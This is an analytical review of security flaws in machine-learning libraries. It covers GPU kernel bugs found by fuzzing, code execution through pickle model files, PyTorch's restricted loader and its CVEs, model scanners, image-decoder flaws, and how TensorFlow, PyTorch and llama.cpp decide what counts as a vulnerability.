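| PyTorch | 2D adaptive average pooling | Out-of-bounds write | Silent |
| PyTorch | 2D replication padding | Out-of-bounds write | Silent |
| PyTorch | 2D adaptive max pooling | Out-of-bounds write | Silent |
| PyTorch | 3D transposed convolution | Out-of-bounds read | Silent |
| PyTorch | 1D reflection padding | Invalid launch size after integer overflow | GPU error |
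| TensorFlow | 2D convolution | Out-of-bounds read | Silent, or a later crash |
| TensorFlow | 2D convolution | Integer overflow in launch size | Failed assertion on the CPU |
| PaddlePaddle | 2D transposed convolution | Integer overflow in tensor size | Failed assertion on the CPU |
| PaddlePaddle | 3D transposed convolution | Invalid settings passed to Nvidia's library | GPU library error |
| PaddlePaddle | 2D transposed convolution | Invalid settings passed to Nvidia's library | GPU library error |
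| PaddlePaddle | 2D transposed convolution | Wrong launch size | GPU error |

In the paper's table, five of the 13 bugs are silent memory errors, or six counting the TensorFlow read that may cause a crash later. The paper concludes that most of the 13 were silent, but this is true only of the seven invalid memory accesses, five of which were silent. By the time of the paper, developers had confirmed eleven of the bugs and fixed a twelfth. The paper gives no CVE number for any of them.

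Six of the 13 involve transposed convolution, which usually enlarges its input, so the size of its output can exceed the 32-bit limit sooner than that of most layers. In the PyTorch case that the paper describes in detail, the code calculated the number of elements in 64 bits, truncated it to 32, and used the result to decide how many groups of threads to launch. Some threads then wrote outside the output. The paper attributes this to launching too few threads, but that would normally leave part of the output unwritten, so the explanation seems incomplete. The paper also calls this bug silent in the text but lists it with a GPU error in the table.

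These bugs differ from most missing-check bugs because the documentation allowed the settings that trigger them. A stricter check could reject extreme values, but fixing the bugs themselves requires correcting the kernel's arithmetic. A model's developer normally sets the strides and padding, so someone who sends an image to a service can influence at most the image's size.

Li, Lu and colleagues also compared GPU-Fuzz with NNSmith, a fuzzer that generates whole networks, by running each on PyTorch five times for four hours. GPU-Fuzz averaged 106 "bugs" per run, of which 26 were memory errors. NNSmith averaged 296, nearly all of them numerical mismatches, and found no memory errors. These must be counts of failing tests, since the whole project found only seven distinct bugs in PyTorch. The paper doesn't state whether NNSmith's tests ran under compute-sanitizer. If they did not, the absence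 of memory errors is partly a result of how the team looked for them.

The team tested PyTorch 2.3.1, released in 2024, so later releases may behave differently. The 13 operators are a small part of what the frameworks offer, and compute-sanitizer can't detect when a kernel writes a wrong value to the correct address.

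## Model files and data files that can run code when opened

Opening a stranger's model file can run the stranger's code even if the library has no bugs. Many people share trained models as pickle files, and a pickle file is a list of instructions that can include calls to Python functions. A photograph holds only data, so it can do this kind of harm only if the code that decodes it has a flaw, such as a missing size check, which developers can repair. Making the ordinary pickle loader safe for untrusted files would require removing the feature that lets it rebuild complex objects.

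### Why a pickle file can run code

Pickle is a module in Python's standard library that turns objects into bytes and rebuilds them later. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes its loader as a virtual machine, a program that carries out simple instructions one at a time. Most instructions create basic values such as numbers, lists and dictionaries. Others import a function or class by name and call it.

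Pickle uses these calls because basic values can't represent every object. For example, loading a tensor may involve reading its numbers from another file. The tensor's class can specify a function that does this. When someone saves the tensor, pickle stores the function's name and arguments in the saved file, and when someone loads that file, pickle calls the function with those arguments.

The ordinary loader accepts any function that Python can import, including functions that start other programs. Whoever wrote the file chose the function, and the loader calls it while reading the file, so inspecting the object afterward can't prevent the call. Kellas and colleagues trace published warnings about this back to 2011.

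Machine-learning developers adopted pickle anyway because it was convenient. It comes with Python and can store almost any object, so a researcher can save a model, its settings and its training progress in one call. `torch.save` still uses pickle by default, according to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*. The risk was small while people mostly opened files that they or their colleagues had made. It grew when model hubs, websites for publishing trained models, made it normal to download models from strangers. Kellas and colleagues count more than 2.1 billion downloads a month from repositories with pickle models on Hugging Face, the largest hub. Researchers have found models there that steal passwords or give an attacker remote control of the machine, and almost all the malicious ones use pickle.

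Estimates of how common pickle remains differ widely. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues examined 16,661 Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads and found pickle models in about 44.9% of them. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found them in 929 of 10,023 popular repositories (9.3%). But the later sample contains only repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, while the earlier one includes older repositories, which often have a pickle copy beside a safer one. *DITTO* also excluded 580 files whose names suggested pickle but which did not need it to load. The comparison suggests that new models seldom use pickle, but it doesn't show that the older files are going away.

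### What the restricted loader and safetensors leave out

Saving a model's weights doesn't require all of pickle's features. PyTorch's developers recommend saving only the state dict, a dictionary that maps the name of each set of weights to a tensor. `torch.save` writes a ZIP archive that stores the numbers in their own entries and uses pickle only for the structure around them. The loader needs just a few functions to rebuild that structure.

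The option `weights_only=True` takes advantage of this. It keeps the pickle format but uses a loader that can import only the functions and classes on an approved list, which is enough for state dicts of ordinary tensors and some basic types. Users can add functions they trust to the list. PyTorch introduced the option in version 1.13, in 2022, and made it the default in version 2.6.

The new default stopped some files from loading. In *BC-Breaking Change*, mikaylagawarecki told PyTorch's developers that state dicts of plain tensors would load as before, but whole saved models would fail. NumPy arrays and other special objects would load only after the user had approved the functions they needed. Kellas and colleagues measured the effect on 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files. In 219 of them (15.4%), the restricted loader would refuse at least one model. Those repositories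 had 79.6 million downloads in a month.

A user whose model fails to load can turn the restriction off. PyTorch's error message mentions this option and warns users to choose it only for files from a trusted source. Some libraries turn the restriction off for their users. Flair, a text-processing library, does so in its own loading function because its models need functions that the restriction blocks. Kellas and colleagues confirmed that one popular Flair model was harmless, but they had to review its operations and read the library's source code, and few users would go that far. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026) reports that adoption of `weights_only` remained low because of compatibility concerns.

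The restricted loader has limits even when it works as intended. PyTorch's developers state that it doesn't protect against denial of service and that memory corruption may still be possible. A file can also load normally and cause a memory error later. In their example, a file contains a tensor of positions and a tensor of values, which the user's own code combines into a sparse tensor. If the positions don't fit the shape, a later operation may read or write out of bounds. This is the missing-check problem again, but the bad tensor comes from a model file.

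Hugging Face released safetensors in September 2022 as a format with no instructions at all. A safetensors file consists of a header and a block of numbers. The header gives each tensor's name, dtype and shape, and the positions where its data begin and end. It has no place for a function to call. The loader still has to check the header, because a tensor with sizes $d_1, \dots, d_n$ and $b$ bytes per element must satisfy

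$$\text{end} - \text{begin} = b \times d_1 \times d_2 \times \dots \times d_n$$

and both positions must lie inside the file. A mistake in this check would be an ordinary parser flaw, which developers can fix without changing the format. The parser is also small enough to review thoroughly, and Kellas and colleagues note that it has been through independent security audits.

Safetensors files don't include the code that defines how a model's layers fit together, so the user has to get that code from somewhere else. The code can be malicious even if the weights are only numbers. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reports three CVEs in diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images. The flaws let a malicious model repository run code on any machine that loaded it, despite the library's safeguard against custom code.

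PyTorch's security policy, *SECURITY.md*, describes safetensors as the safest option but the most restrictive in what it can store, and recommends running untrusted models in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. Safetensors joined the PyTorch Foundation, which oversees PyTorch, in April 2026 (Linux Foundation, *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project*, 2026).

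### Flaws in PyTorch's restricted loader

CVE-2025-32434 let a model file execute commands even when PyTorch loaded it with `weights_only=True`. The flaw was serious partly because PyTorch's documentation had treated this way of loading as safe, as Ji'an Zhou pointed out in the advisory.

The advisory lists versions 1.0.0 to 2.5.1 as affected, but the option did not exist before 1.13. Earlier releases can't have this flaw, but they are no safer because they offer only the unrestricted loader.

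Zhou found a second flaw, which GitHub published on 27 January 2026 as CVE-2026-24747. According to OSV's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026), the loader did not properly check whether an instruction suited the type of object it changed, or whether a tensor's declared number of elements matched the data in the archive. A malicious file could therefore corrupt memory and possibly run code. The flaw affects versions before 2.10.0. Its score is 8.8, and would be slightly higher if a user did not have to open the file.

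The second missing check is much like the kernel flaws in which a tensor's metadata and storage don't match. As with many of those flaws, the CWE types don't identify a mismatch. NVD's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) lists code injection (CWE-94) and unsafe deserialization (CWE-502). The OSV record names the affected package `pytorch`, but Python users install it as `torch`, so a tool that matched package names against this record alone could miss the flaw.

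Another loading flaw, CVE-2026-4538, followed in March 2026. It is a deserialization flaw in the code that opens `.pt2` files, PyTorch's format for exported programs. NVD's *CVE-2026-4538* lists version 2.10.0 as affected and says the attack requires local access. It also says the project had received a pull request about the problem but had not yet responded. The severity scores differ again. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4538* (2026) gives 5.3 under CVSS version 3 and 4.8 under version 4, while OSV's *PYSEC-2026-139* (2026) gives 7.8 under version 3.1 and assumes high impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability.

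The security company Corgea lists no other PyTorch CVEs from 2026, and so no later flaw in the `weights_only` loader. Its page gives a total of 45 advisories, but 13 CVE numbers appear twice, so there are only 32 different records. One of these is a deserialization report from 2024 that is marked as withdrawn.

### Files from NumPy, Keras and TensorFlow

NumPy's own file format stores an ordinary array as a short header followed by the raw numbers, and uses pickle only for arrays of general Python objects. Until 2019, `numpy.load` unpickled such arrays by default, so a file that looked like a table of numbers could run code. CVE-2019-6446 covers this behaviour and has a severity score of 9.8. The official record marks it as disputed, on the grounds that loading pickled objects is legitimate when the source is trusted.

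The dispute is about whether the function had a bug or the user was wrong to trust the file. NumPy's developers avoided most of the problem by changing the default in version 1.16.3, so that `numpy.load` does not load pickled data unless the caller sets `allow_pickle=True`. The change probably broke less code than PyTorch's, because most saved NumPy arrays contain only numbers.

Keras, a library for building neural networks, had a similar weakness without using pickle. *Machine Learning Models are Code* (2023), a report by the security company HiddenLayer, examined Lambda layers, which let a developer put any Python function into a model. When a model was saved in the older HDF5 format, Keras stored the function's compiled code in the file and restored it on loading. HiddenLayer tested Keras 2.11.0, released in November 2022, and Keras's developers later added a safe mode.

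Safe mode has also had flaws. CVE-2025-1550 allowed a malicious file in the newer `.keras` format to run code even with safe mode on, and the developers fixed it in version 3.9. Until version 3.11.3, Keras ignored the safe mode setting for files in the older format without warning the user (CVE-2025-9905).

HiddenLayer found that TensorFlow's SavedModel format, which stores a computation graph, can't carry arbitrary Python code. But the graph can use TensorFlow operators that read and write files, with all the permissions of the TensorFlow process. The danger therefore comes from running the model, whereas a malicious pickle file can run code as soon as it is opened. HiddenLayer reported the file access to Google, which decided not to track it as a security bug and recommended running untrusted models in a sandbox. This is consistent with the TensorFlow project's position that models are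 programs.

A model in any format can also arrive inside an archive such as a ZIP file. Each entry in an archive has a path, and a program that unpacks the archive has to check that the path stays inside the intended folder. Without this check, an entry can overwrite a file elsewhere, perhaps one that the computer will later execute. MLeap, a library for running trained models in production, had a flaw of this kind (CVE-2023-5245) in its own code for unpacking TensorFlow models, so updating TensorFlow would not have fixed it. According to *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, the security company Protect AI scanned 4.47 million model versions and reported in August 2025 that unsafe extraction was an emerging threat that existing tools missed.

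### How much a scan can show

Many organisations can't refuse all pickle files, so they scan them before opening them. A scanner identifies the functions and classes that a file would import, without calling them, and checks their names against a denylist or an allowlist. A scanner with a denylist flags only the names known to be dangerous, while one with an allowlist flags every name not known to be harmless.

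Qin and colleagues ran three scanners on pickle models for which Hugging Face showed no scan result. The team regarded all of these models as harmless, so every flag was a false alarm:

| Scanner | Method | Models it could scan | False alarms among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Denylist | 69.5% | 0% |
| PickleScan | Both lists | 98.4% | 22.8% |
| Fickling | Allowlist | 99.6% | 99.4% |

Fickling's result is nearly useless for deciding which models to load, because it flags almost all of them. Many harmless models use functions outside any short list of approved ones, and an attacker could misuse some of the same functions, so a function's name alone often doesn't show whether a model is safe.

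PickleScan flagged 177 of the 706 models in the benign set (25.1%). These models are not a random sample of what people download. They seem to be the 685 models without a scan result plus 21 that Hugging Face had labelled unsafe, and they exclude thousands that it had labelled safe. If so, all 21 "unsafe" labels were false alarms. Of the 8,859 files with a scan result, Hugging Face had marked 2,998 (about a third) "caution". Users who see that label so often will probably learn to ignore it.

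Scanners also miss attacks. *PyTorch Users at Risk* (December 2025), from the security company JFrog, describes three flaws in PickleScan, the scanner that Hugging Face uses. Each had a severity score of 9.3 and allowed a malicious model to pass the scan. JFrog had already published an advisory for one of them, CVE-2025-10155, in September. That flaw affects PickleScan versions up to 0.0.30 and is fixed in 0.0.31. A scanner flaw can lead someone to open a file they would otherwise have distrusted, though the flaw itself doesn't run any code.

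PickleBall, a more recent tool by Kellas and colleagues, analyses a library's source code to work out which functions its models legitimately need, and blocks everything else during loading. It loaded 79.8% of 252 harmless models and blocked all 84 malicious ones, adding about 2.6% to loading time. Users would have to handle the remaining fifth of the harmless models some other way.

DITTO, the scanner that Qin and colleagues built, follows a file's instructions without executing the sensitive ones and judges how the model would use each function. It caught all 92 malicious models in the team's collection and raised false alarms on 0.7% of 959 harmless ones. Those results are much better, but the team chose the attacks in the collection, so the results don't show how well DITTO would detect attacks nobody has thought of yet. A clean scan is a good reason to worry less about a file from a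 known source, but it is only weak evidence that a file from an unknown source is safe.

### Flaws in image and audio decoders

Images and recordings contain no instructions for the computer to carry out, but opening them can be dangerous because decoders, which are usually written in C or C++, have to interpret sizes and offsets from the file. Of the fifteen flaws that Xiao and colleagues listed in 2017, twelve led to a crash or a hang, two were heap overflows and one was an integer overflow. The affected code included OpenCV, NumPy, the image libraries OpenEXR and libjasper, and a Python module for reading sound files.

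OpenCV had a flaw in how it read BMP images. A BMP file may include a table of colours, and its header gives the number of colours in the table. OpenCV reserved room for 256 colours but copied as many as the header specified, so a file with a larger number could overwrite the memory beyond. Xiao and colleagues used such an image to take control of a sample program for Caffe. OpenCV's developers confirmed this and other flaws, and patched many of them as the team suggested. One change was to check an image's width, height and total number of pixels against upper limits before decoding starts.

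An attacker can also use a decoder flaw to change a model's answer. Xiao and colleagues point out that an out-of-bounds write could overwrite the classification result or make the program skip part of the model. They also noticed that, even without a memory error, frameworks and ordinary image viewers sometimes decoded the same file differently, so someone who checked the training images in a viewer might not see what the model would learn from.

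Flaws of this sort still turn up. In 2023, TensorFlow's developers fixed an integer overflow in its GIF decoder. The Hacker News' *Critical Flaw in Python's Popular Pillow Image Library Allows Code Execution* (2026) reports that version 13.0.0 of Pillow, which many Python programs use to load images, fixed flaws in its handling of EPS, JPEG and TIFF files. Some of these flaws could let a crafted image execute commands through Ghostscript, a separate program. EPS falls between the two kinds of file because it is based on PostScript, a programming language for describing pages, so the computer has to run a program contained in the file to display the image.

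Whether model files or data files deserve more attention depends on who supplies them. A photo-labeling service usually loads one model of its own but opens many images uploaded by the public, so its image decoder is more exposed than its model loader. A researcher who tries new models from a hub every week faces more risk from pickle files.

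## Which flaws the projects accept as vulnerabilities

Whether a library's developers accept a flaw as a vulnerability also depends largely on who supplies the file or tensor that triggers it. Each big project publishes a threat model, a statement of which inputs and users it trusts and which it defends against. TensorFlow narrowed its threat model in 2023, so a crash that received a TensorFlow CVE in 2022 might now count as an ordinary bug.

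### TensorFlow's old and new rules

TensorFlow's earlier and current policies share the principle that models are programs and that untrusted models belong in a sandbox, but they differ in how they treat flaws in operators.

Under the earlier rule, any bug that made TensorFlow "access memory it does not own" or "terminate in an unclean way" was a vulnerability. The developers did not count file writes by an operator designed to write files, but they did count a matrix multiplication that let someone run arbitrary code. A graph that requested more memory than the machine had was not a vulnerability, as long as TensorFlow returned an error. A failed `CHECK`, which ends the process, was one, apparently even if only the model's own author could trigger it.

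Under the present rule, memory corruption in an operator counts only if an attacker can reach and exploit it through "production-grade, benign models", meaning models that an honest developer would deploy. The developers ask for an attack scenario that explains who gains what, and for a demonstration against one of the models that Alphabet, Google's parent company, has published on TensorFlow Hub. They exclude denial of service that one model causes on a server it shares with others, because models can exhaust resources in many ways and whoever runs the server can limit requests or restart it automatically.

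TensorFlow's policy lists file formats, including PNG, BMP, GIF, WAV and CSV, that the library should handle safely even when the files come from untrusted sources. The overflow that a GIF of 346 Full HD frames could cause would therefore still qualify as a vulnerability. JPEG, the most common format for photographs, is not on the list, so a service that accepts photographs should decode them in a sandbox.

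TensorFlow seems to have changed its rules in steps during 2023. Its earlier policy promised security patches for every release up to a year old. On 20 March 2023, in the notes for version 2.11.1, TensorFlow announced that this version would get no further fixes and advised users to move to the latest one, although the 2.11 series was only a few months old. By 25 August, it had also moved vulnerability reports from an email address to Google's Bug Hunters form, which the present policy still uses. In a GitHub thread that psmoros (2023) opened to ask Keras for a security contact, a developer suggested that Keras "similarly update" its instructions and send reporters to that form. TensorFlow most likely adopted its narrower definition of a vulnerability between those two dates.

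Another participant in the thread argued that security issues in Keras itself could have only limited impact because it contained no C++. That was too optimistic, given the later flaws in Keras's safe mode.

### PyTorch and llama.cpp

PyTorch 1.13.1 came with a security policy of a few lines, *Reporting Security Issues*, which asked people to report vulnerabilities but did not define them. By version 2.6.0, PyTorch's *Security Policy* had a full threat model, which begins from the principle that models are programs. It describes the distributed features, which let several machines train one model together, as intended only for internal networks. These features accept connections from anywhere and run the work they receive without checks, so anyone on the network can run code as the user who started PyTorch. The developers don't regard this as a vulnerability.

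PyTorch's security policy, as written, excludes more flaws than the project does in practice. It excludes every topic under the heading "Using Pytorch Securely", including untrusted input, so read literally it would exclude a flaw that lets an image corrupt memory. The same part of the policy describes loading with `weights_only=True` as secure "to our knowledge", yet the project accepted CVE-2025-32434, which broke that protection. The developers seem to accept a flaw when it breaks something they have told users is safe. This rule is reasonable, but PyTorch has made far fewer such promises than TensorFlow and has no list of safe input formats.

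llama.cpp is a C and C++ program for running language models on ordinary computers. It isn't a general ML library, but it has the same kinds of kernels and a similar dispute about its scope. ngxson (2026), in *security*, proposed to "narrow down the scope of what we consider a vulnerability", and another developer approved the change on 11 January. llama.cpp's *Security Policy* now defines the scope by folder. It covers the core code, the tensor library, the Python package for model files and the server program. For the server, it excludes experimental features and any bug that can lead to denial of service. Volunteers maintain the project and ask for at least 90 days to repair a flaw. They reject reports written entirely by AI and require a working proof of concept.

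llama.cpp's policy is unclear about a common case, a malformed model file that overflows a buffer. The code that reads model files is in scope, but "untrusted models" is among the topics that the developers don't consider vulnerabilities, so both rules seem to apply.

The agreement among the three projects is weaker evidence than it looks, because they share some of their wording. PyTorch and llama.cpp use the same sentences about how far to trust a model, and llama.cpp's advice on servers shared by several customers closely follows TensorFlow's.

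### TensorFlow's CVE totals by year

The yearly number of TensorFlow CVEs fell steeply after 2022. The table below gives yearly figures from stack.watch's *Google Tensorflow*, a page that tracks CVE records by product. The last column shows the numbers that Lai and colleagues described as "exponential growth".

| Year | New CVE records | Running total | Figure in Lai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
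| 2019 | 7 | 7 | |
| 2020 | 35 | 42 | 34 |
| 2021 | 201 | 243 | 243 |
| 2022 | 164 | 407 | 407 (to 10 January 2023) |
| 2023 | 22 | 429 | |
| 2024 | 1 | 430 | |
| 2025 | 2 | 432 | |

The 243 and 407 are running totals, which can't fall, while the 34 is roughly one year's count. *Security Knowledge-Guided Fuzzing of Deep Learning Libraries* (2023) supports this reading, since it describes a review of "all 407 reports" on TensorFlow's advisory page. The yearly number rose nearly sixfold from 2020 to 2021 and then dropped by 18%.

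The match is also a partial check against NVD, because Lai and colleagues took their 407 records from it. *Google tensorflow Vulnerabilities*, which uses the CVE Program's data, has 432 records for the whole period, the same as the sum of the yearly figures. The two pages probably draw on the same source, so their agreement doesn't confirm that each record belongs to TensorFlow.

A few of the records are not about flaws in TensorFlow itself. One of the 22 from 2023 is CVE-2023-5245, the archive flaw in MLeap's own code. One of the two from 2025 concerns TensorFlow Serving, a separate program for running models on a server. The other is the disputed case of random output from a compiled embedding. The page also omits CVE-2025-55559, the crash in the XLA compiler. It has no records for 2026, but another listing, titled *TensorFlow*, has one from February 2026 (CVE-2026-2492), about how TensorFlow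 finds its HDF5 library. These corrections change the small counts considerably, but the drop from hundreds to a handful remains.

Counting a database's entries by publication date can also make old flaws look new. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3189* (2026) is a July 2026 entry for a flaw that TensorFlow fixed in March 2023, and it lists two other entries from the same Python advisory database for the same CVE.

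### Why the records nearly stopped

The number of records fell abruptly after March 2023. Excluding the MLeap record, 2023 has 21 records, 20 dated 25 March and one dated 27 March. The next record for TensorFlow itself appeared on 30 July 2024. According to Safety CLI's *PyPi*, TensorFlow had fixed that flaw on 30 May 2023, so it went fourteen months after the fix without a public CVE record.

The change in policy is the most likely main cause of such a sudden stop. Of the 21 records from March 2023, 13 describe only a crash, from a null pointer, an arithmetic exception, a failed check or a segmentation fault. The old rule covered all of these, but under the present rule most would need evidence that a real model exposes them. The records stopped in March and the new policy may have come as late as August, but the developers could have changed their practice before they rewrote the document.

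PyTorch's developers seldom published CVEs. When *Security Knowledge-Guided Fuzzing* collected its data, TensorFlow had 407 advisories and PyTorch had four CVEs, a ratio of about a hundred to one. The study therefore searched PyTorch's issue tracker for security problems. Its final sample had 278 records from TensorFlow and 98 from PyTorch, a ratio of less than three to one. The second ratio is only rough, because the study chose the two sets by different methods, but the first clearly reflects publishing habits more than differences in the code.

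A fall in the number of reports may also have contributed. A few teams can produce most of a year's advisories, so the total can drop quickly if they lose interest. In TensorFlow's list, four of the last five advisories from 2023 credit the AI security team of the Chinese company Qihoo 360. Researchers were also running automatic tools on TensorFlow at the time. Christou, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *IvySyn*, report 39 CVEs from one such tool, across TensorFlow and PyTorch. Money may matter too, since Google's reward programme for open-source flaws generally doesn't pay when the root cause lies in someone else's use of the library.

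Some reports still came in, however. The *tensorflow / tensorflow* page on huntr, a site that pays for flaw reports, lists 13 reports dated 2024 or 2025. They include null pointers, arithmetic exceptions and a heap read. The site marks each one as informative, not applicable, invalid, spam or closed by the reporter, and none has a CVE. Two similar crash reports from 31 March 2023, six days after TensorFlow published CVEs for the same types of crash, are marked "not applicable". The site doesn't explain these labels, and some of the reports may have been wrong.

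The hardest explanation to test is that fewer flaws remain. TensorFlow's developers repaired over 400 reported flaws, and some of those repairs must have removed other flaws nearby, so new ones may well be harder to find. But the GPU-Fuzz team still found two bugs in TensorFlow's GPU code.

We can't tell from the public data how much each cause contributed. Reports sent through Google's form are private, so outsiders don't know how many arrived after 2023 or why the developers rejected them. Classifying the fixes made since 2023 under the old rule would show whether the developers are still fixing such flaws at the old rate. Until someone does this, the fall from 164 to 22 to 1 is not evidence that TensorFlow has become safer.

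### Disputed and withdrawn PyTorch records

PyTorch's CVE count, by contrast, rose. Corgea lists 32 different PyTorch CVEs, 24 of them with 2025 numbers. Some of the increase comes from organisations outside the project.

For example, VulDB, a vulnerability database that can also issue CVE numbers, published CVE-2025-2953 in March 2025 for a denial of service in one of PyTorch's pooling functions. The attack requires local access. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-2953 Detail*, the flaw's "real existence" is "still doubted", and the record points to PyTorch's warning about unknown models. NVD marks the record as disputed, but this label doesn't invalidate the CVE number, and other databases copy it.

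Vulnerability databases also score the flaw differently. Under CVSS version 4, VulDB gave it 4.8, while OSV's *GHSA-3749-ghw9-m3mg* (2025), a copy of GitHub's advisory, gives 1.9. The two rate the attack and its effects identically, and GitHub's score is lower only because its advisory also records that a proof of concept exists. Under version 3, GitHub's score is 3.3, while OSV's *PYSEC-2025-191* (2025), from the Python advisory database, gives 5.5 because it rates the loss of availability as high instead of low. Corgea lists the flaw twice, once as low and once as medium.

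Users don't always learn that a report has been withdrawn. The advisory for CVE-2024-7804, a report of unsafe deserialization in PyTorch, now has a title beginning "Withdrawn Advisory", but Corgea still lists it as critical with a score of 9.8. CVE-2025-32434, a real flaw in PyTorch's restricted loader, has the same score, and CVE-2026-24747, a second flaw in that loader, has a score of 8.8. A user who sorts by severity would see the withdrawn report before the second loader flaw.

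Version ranges can mislead as well. OSV's *PYSEC-2025-209* (2025) describes a crash in PyTorch 2.7.0 when the compiler handles a certain combination of operations. It marks every version from 1.0.0 as affected, including releases that predate the compiler. Its score of 7.5 is based on an attack that anyone on the network can carry out without an account, although whoever triggers the crash has to choose the model's operations. For TensorFlow, Snyk's *tensorflow@2.11.1 vulnerabilities* includes an archive-extraction flaw that the vendor disputes. It lists no version free of known vulnerabilities, so a company that requires a clean scan could not meet its rule by updating.

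The project decides which flaws to repair and announce, but anyone authorized to issue CVE numbers can create a record, and each database decides how to present it. Scanners mostly repeat what the databases show. To find out whether the project accepts a flaw as a vulnerability, a user has to read the record itself, including any dispute.

### Whether the caller is trusted

The maintainers' case is strongest for crashes caused by an operator's settings, such as strides and axes, because the model's developer normally chooses those settings. As NumPy's maintainers argued about dtypes, a caller with that much control has little to gain from a crash. Publishing these crashes also creates work, because every company that uses the library has to assess each CVE and volunteers have to answer each report.

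Researchers reply that the caller is often a service handling strangers' requests. Christou and colleagues use IBM's Watson Discovery, a search and text-analysis product that uses TensorFlow internally, as their standard example of a victim. IBM has listed TensorFlow memory errors as vulnerabilities in the product, which an attacker could exploit "by sending a specially-crafted request". In *SkipFuzz*, Kang, Rattanukul and colleagues (2022) likewise argue that attackers could use library crashes to stop applications. TensorFlow's maintainers once took a similar view. In the record for CVE-2023-25661, a crash in a 3D transposed convolution, they describe the layer as very common and warn that attackers could target cloud services, but only if they can provide input to that call.

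None of this shows that an attack on a real service works. Christou and colleagues state that their tool doesn't automate exploitation from end to end, and IBM's wording may be standard text for any flaw in a dependency. *Google tensorflow Vulnerabilities* lists a public exploit for 260 of the 432 CVEs, but none of the 432 is in CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. Their absence from the catalogue is only modest evidence for the maintainers' position, because companies seldom publish the cause of a crash.

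The disagreement is mostly about which parts of a tensor an untrusted user controls. Users normally control the values and often the size or length of the input. An index taken from a request, or a sequence length that makes a multiplication overflow, can therefore reach a kernel through a non-malicious model, while an unusual axis rarely can. TensorFlow's current test makes roughly the right distinction, but its requirement of a demonstration on one of Alphabet's models is too narrow, because an operator that many companies use in their recommendation systems may not appear in any of those models.

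The maintainers' argument also assumes callers know what to check. Google's reward rules, for instance, exclude cases where other people's code passes unsanitised input to functions "documented to accept sanitized inputs". But Kang and colleagues point out that the input constraints of most functions in these libraries are unknown. A service can't enforce undocumented constraints, but the library's developers can add one check that protects every caller. This is a good reason to fix such crashes, though it doesn't by itself make each one a vulnerability.

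llama.cpp's exclusion of denial of service is harder to defend, because answering other people's requests is what a server is for. The project's answer is that nobody should expose its server to an untrusted network. That is consistent, but it leaves users who do so anyway without a CVE to warn them.

Flaws still get CVE numbers when it is clear how an outsider could reach them. stack.watch's *Pytorch Pytorch* lists two CVEs from 2026 in PyTorch's companion projects. The July one is for the image library torchvision, whose GIF decoder copies data without limiting the length, so a malicious file can crash the program or expose nearby memory. The November one is for the model server TorchServe, where a local user could replace the code that handles a model.

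## How the flaws compare with those of ordinary software

The flaw in torchvision's GIF decoder could occur in any program that opens images. Many flaws in ML libraries are just as ordinary, so it is unclear how far these libraries differ from other software. Harzevili and colleagues tried to find out by comparing the 683 flaws in their study with an older study of general-purpose software. *Bug Characteristics in Open Source Software* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2014) sampled bug reports from the Linux kernel, the Mozilla browser suite and the Apache web server, and sorted 583 bugs by cause and effect.

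Harzevili and colleagues drew four main conclusions:

- Memory leaks are the most common type of flaw in both kinds of software.
- Integer overflow is much more prominent in ML libraries.
- Errors in program logic, or "semantic" bugs, dominate the general projects, at 70.1% in Linux, 82.5% in Apache and 87.0% in Mozilla. In ML libraries, the largest group of causes concerns data types and tensor properties, at 31.4%.
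- Bugs in the general projects mostly make the program do the wrong thing, while flaws in ML libraries mostly crash it.

### Testing the comparison with Linux, Mozilla and Apache

Neither sample supports the conclusion about leaks. In the ML sample, integer overflows (145) outnumber leaks (133). In the general sample, leaks are the most common type only among memory bugs, and in Apache null-pointer errors are more common. Tan and colleagues report percentages that work out to about 24 leaks among the 583 bugs, or 4%, and warn that their figures for leaks have wide margins of error.

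Their study also can't show that integer overflow is rare in ordinary software, because it has no category for overflows. An overflow that led to a bad memory access would count as a memory bug, and most others would count as semantic bugs.

The semantic group is so large because it contains every bug that concerns neither memory nor concurrency, including missing features, typos and buttons that do the wrong thing. Half of Mozilla's bugs were in its graphical interface, which ML libraries don't have. A search for security fixes would exclude missing features, because they aren't security flaws. Harzevili and colleagues acknowledge that the older study mixes general and security bugs, but still describe its percentages as "semantic vulnerabilities".

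Tan and colleagues also studied 1,387 security bugs that NVD had recorded and classified for the same three projects, and this second set makes a much better comparison. A newer paper, *A comprehensive study on security bug characteristics* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2021), covers 1,076 fixed security bugs from 2015 to 2019 in Firefox, the Linux kernel, Eclipse (a set of programming tools) and two Apache servers.

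The ML flaws can be sorted in roughly the same way. Leaks, null pointers, uses after free, buffer errors and uninitialised resources count as memory bugs, and races and deadlocks count as concurrency bugs. Everything else, including numeric errors and infinite loops, goes into the remaining category.

| Sample | Memory | Concurrency | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| All bugs in Mozilla, Apache and Linux, to 2010 | 12–16% | 1–14% | 70–87% |
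| Security bugs in the same three projects | 28–35% | 1–4% | 62–72% |
| Security bugs in five projects, 2015–2019 | 42% | 4% | 54% |
| The Linux kernel's part of those | 52% | 9% | 39% |
| Seven ML libraries, to 2021 | 50% | 7% | 43% |

Most of the contrast disappears when only security flaws are compared. The ML libraries then closely resemble the Linux kernel, which also consists mainly of C code that manages its own memory. Memory errors caused only 13.1% of the security bugs in Eclipse and 5.6% in Apache Tomcat, both written in Java. The programming language seems to matter more here than whether the software does machine learning.

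Small differences between the rows mean little. The two studies of security bugs in the Linux kernel found that memory errors made up 34.5% and 52.1% of them, so covering a different period and using different rules for classifying bugs can change the result by almost 18 points. The ML figure would fall to 42% if the 54 uninitialised-resource flaws were not counted as memory errors.

The difference in numeric flaws is too large to explain this way. Numeric flaws make up 28.9% of the ML sample, or 24.6% without the 30 cases of insufficient precision, but 3.2% of Wei and colleagues' sample and 4.4% of its Linux part. Harzevili and colleagues cite a study of all bugs in numerical libraries in which 32% were numeric, so the high share probably doesn't result from searching for security fixes.

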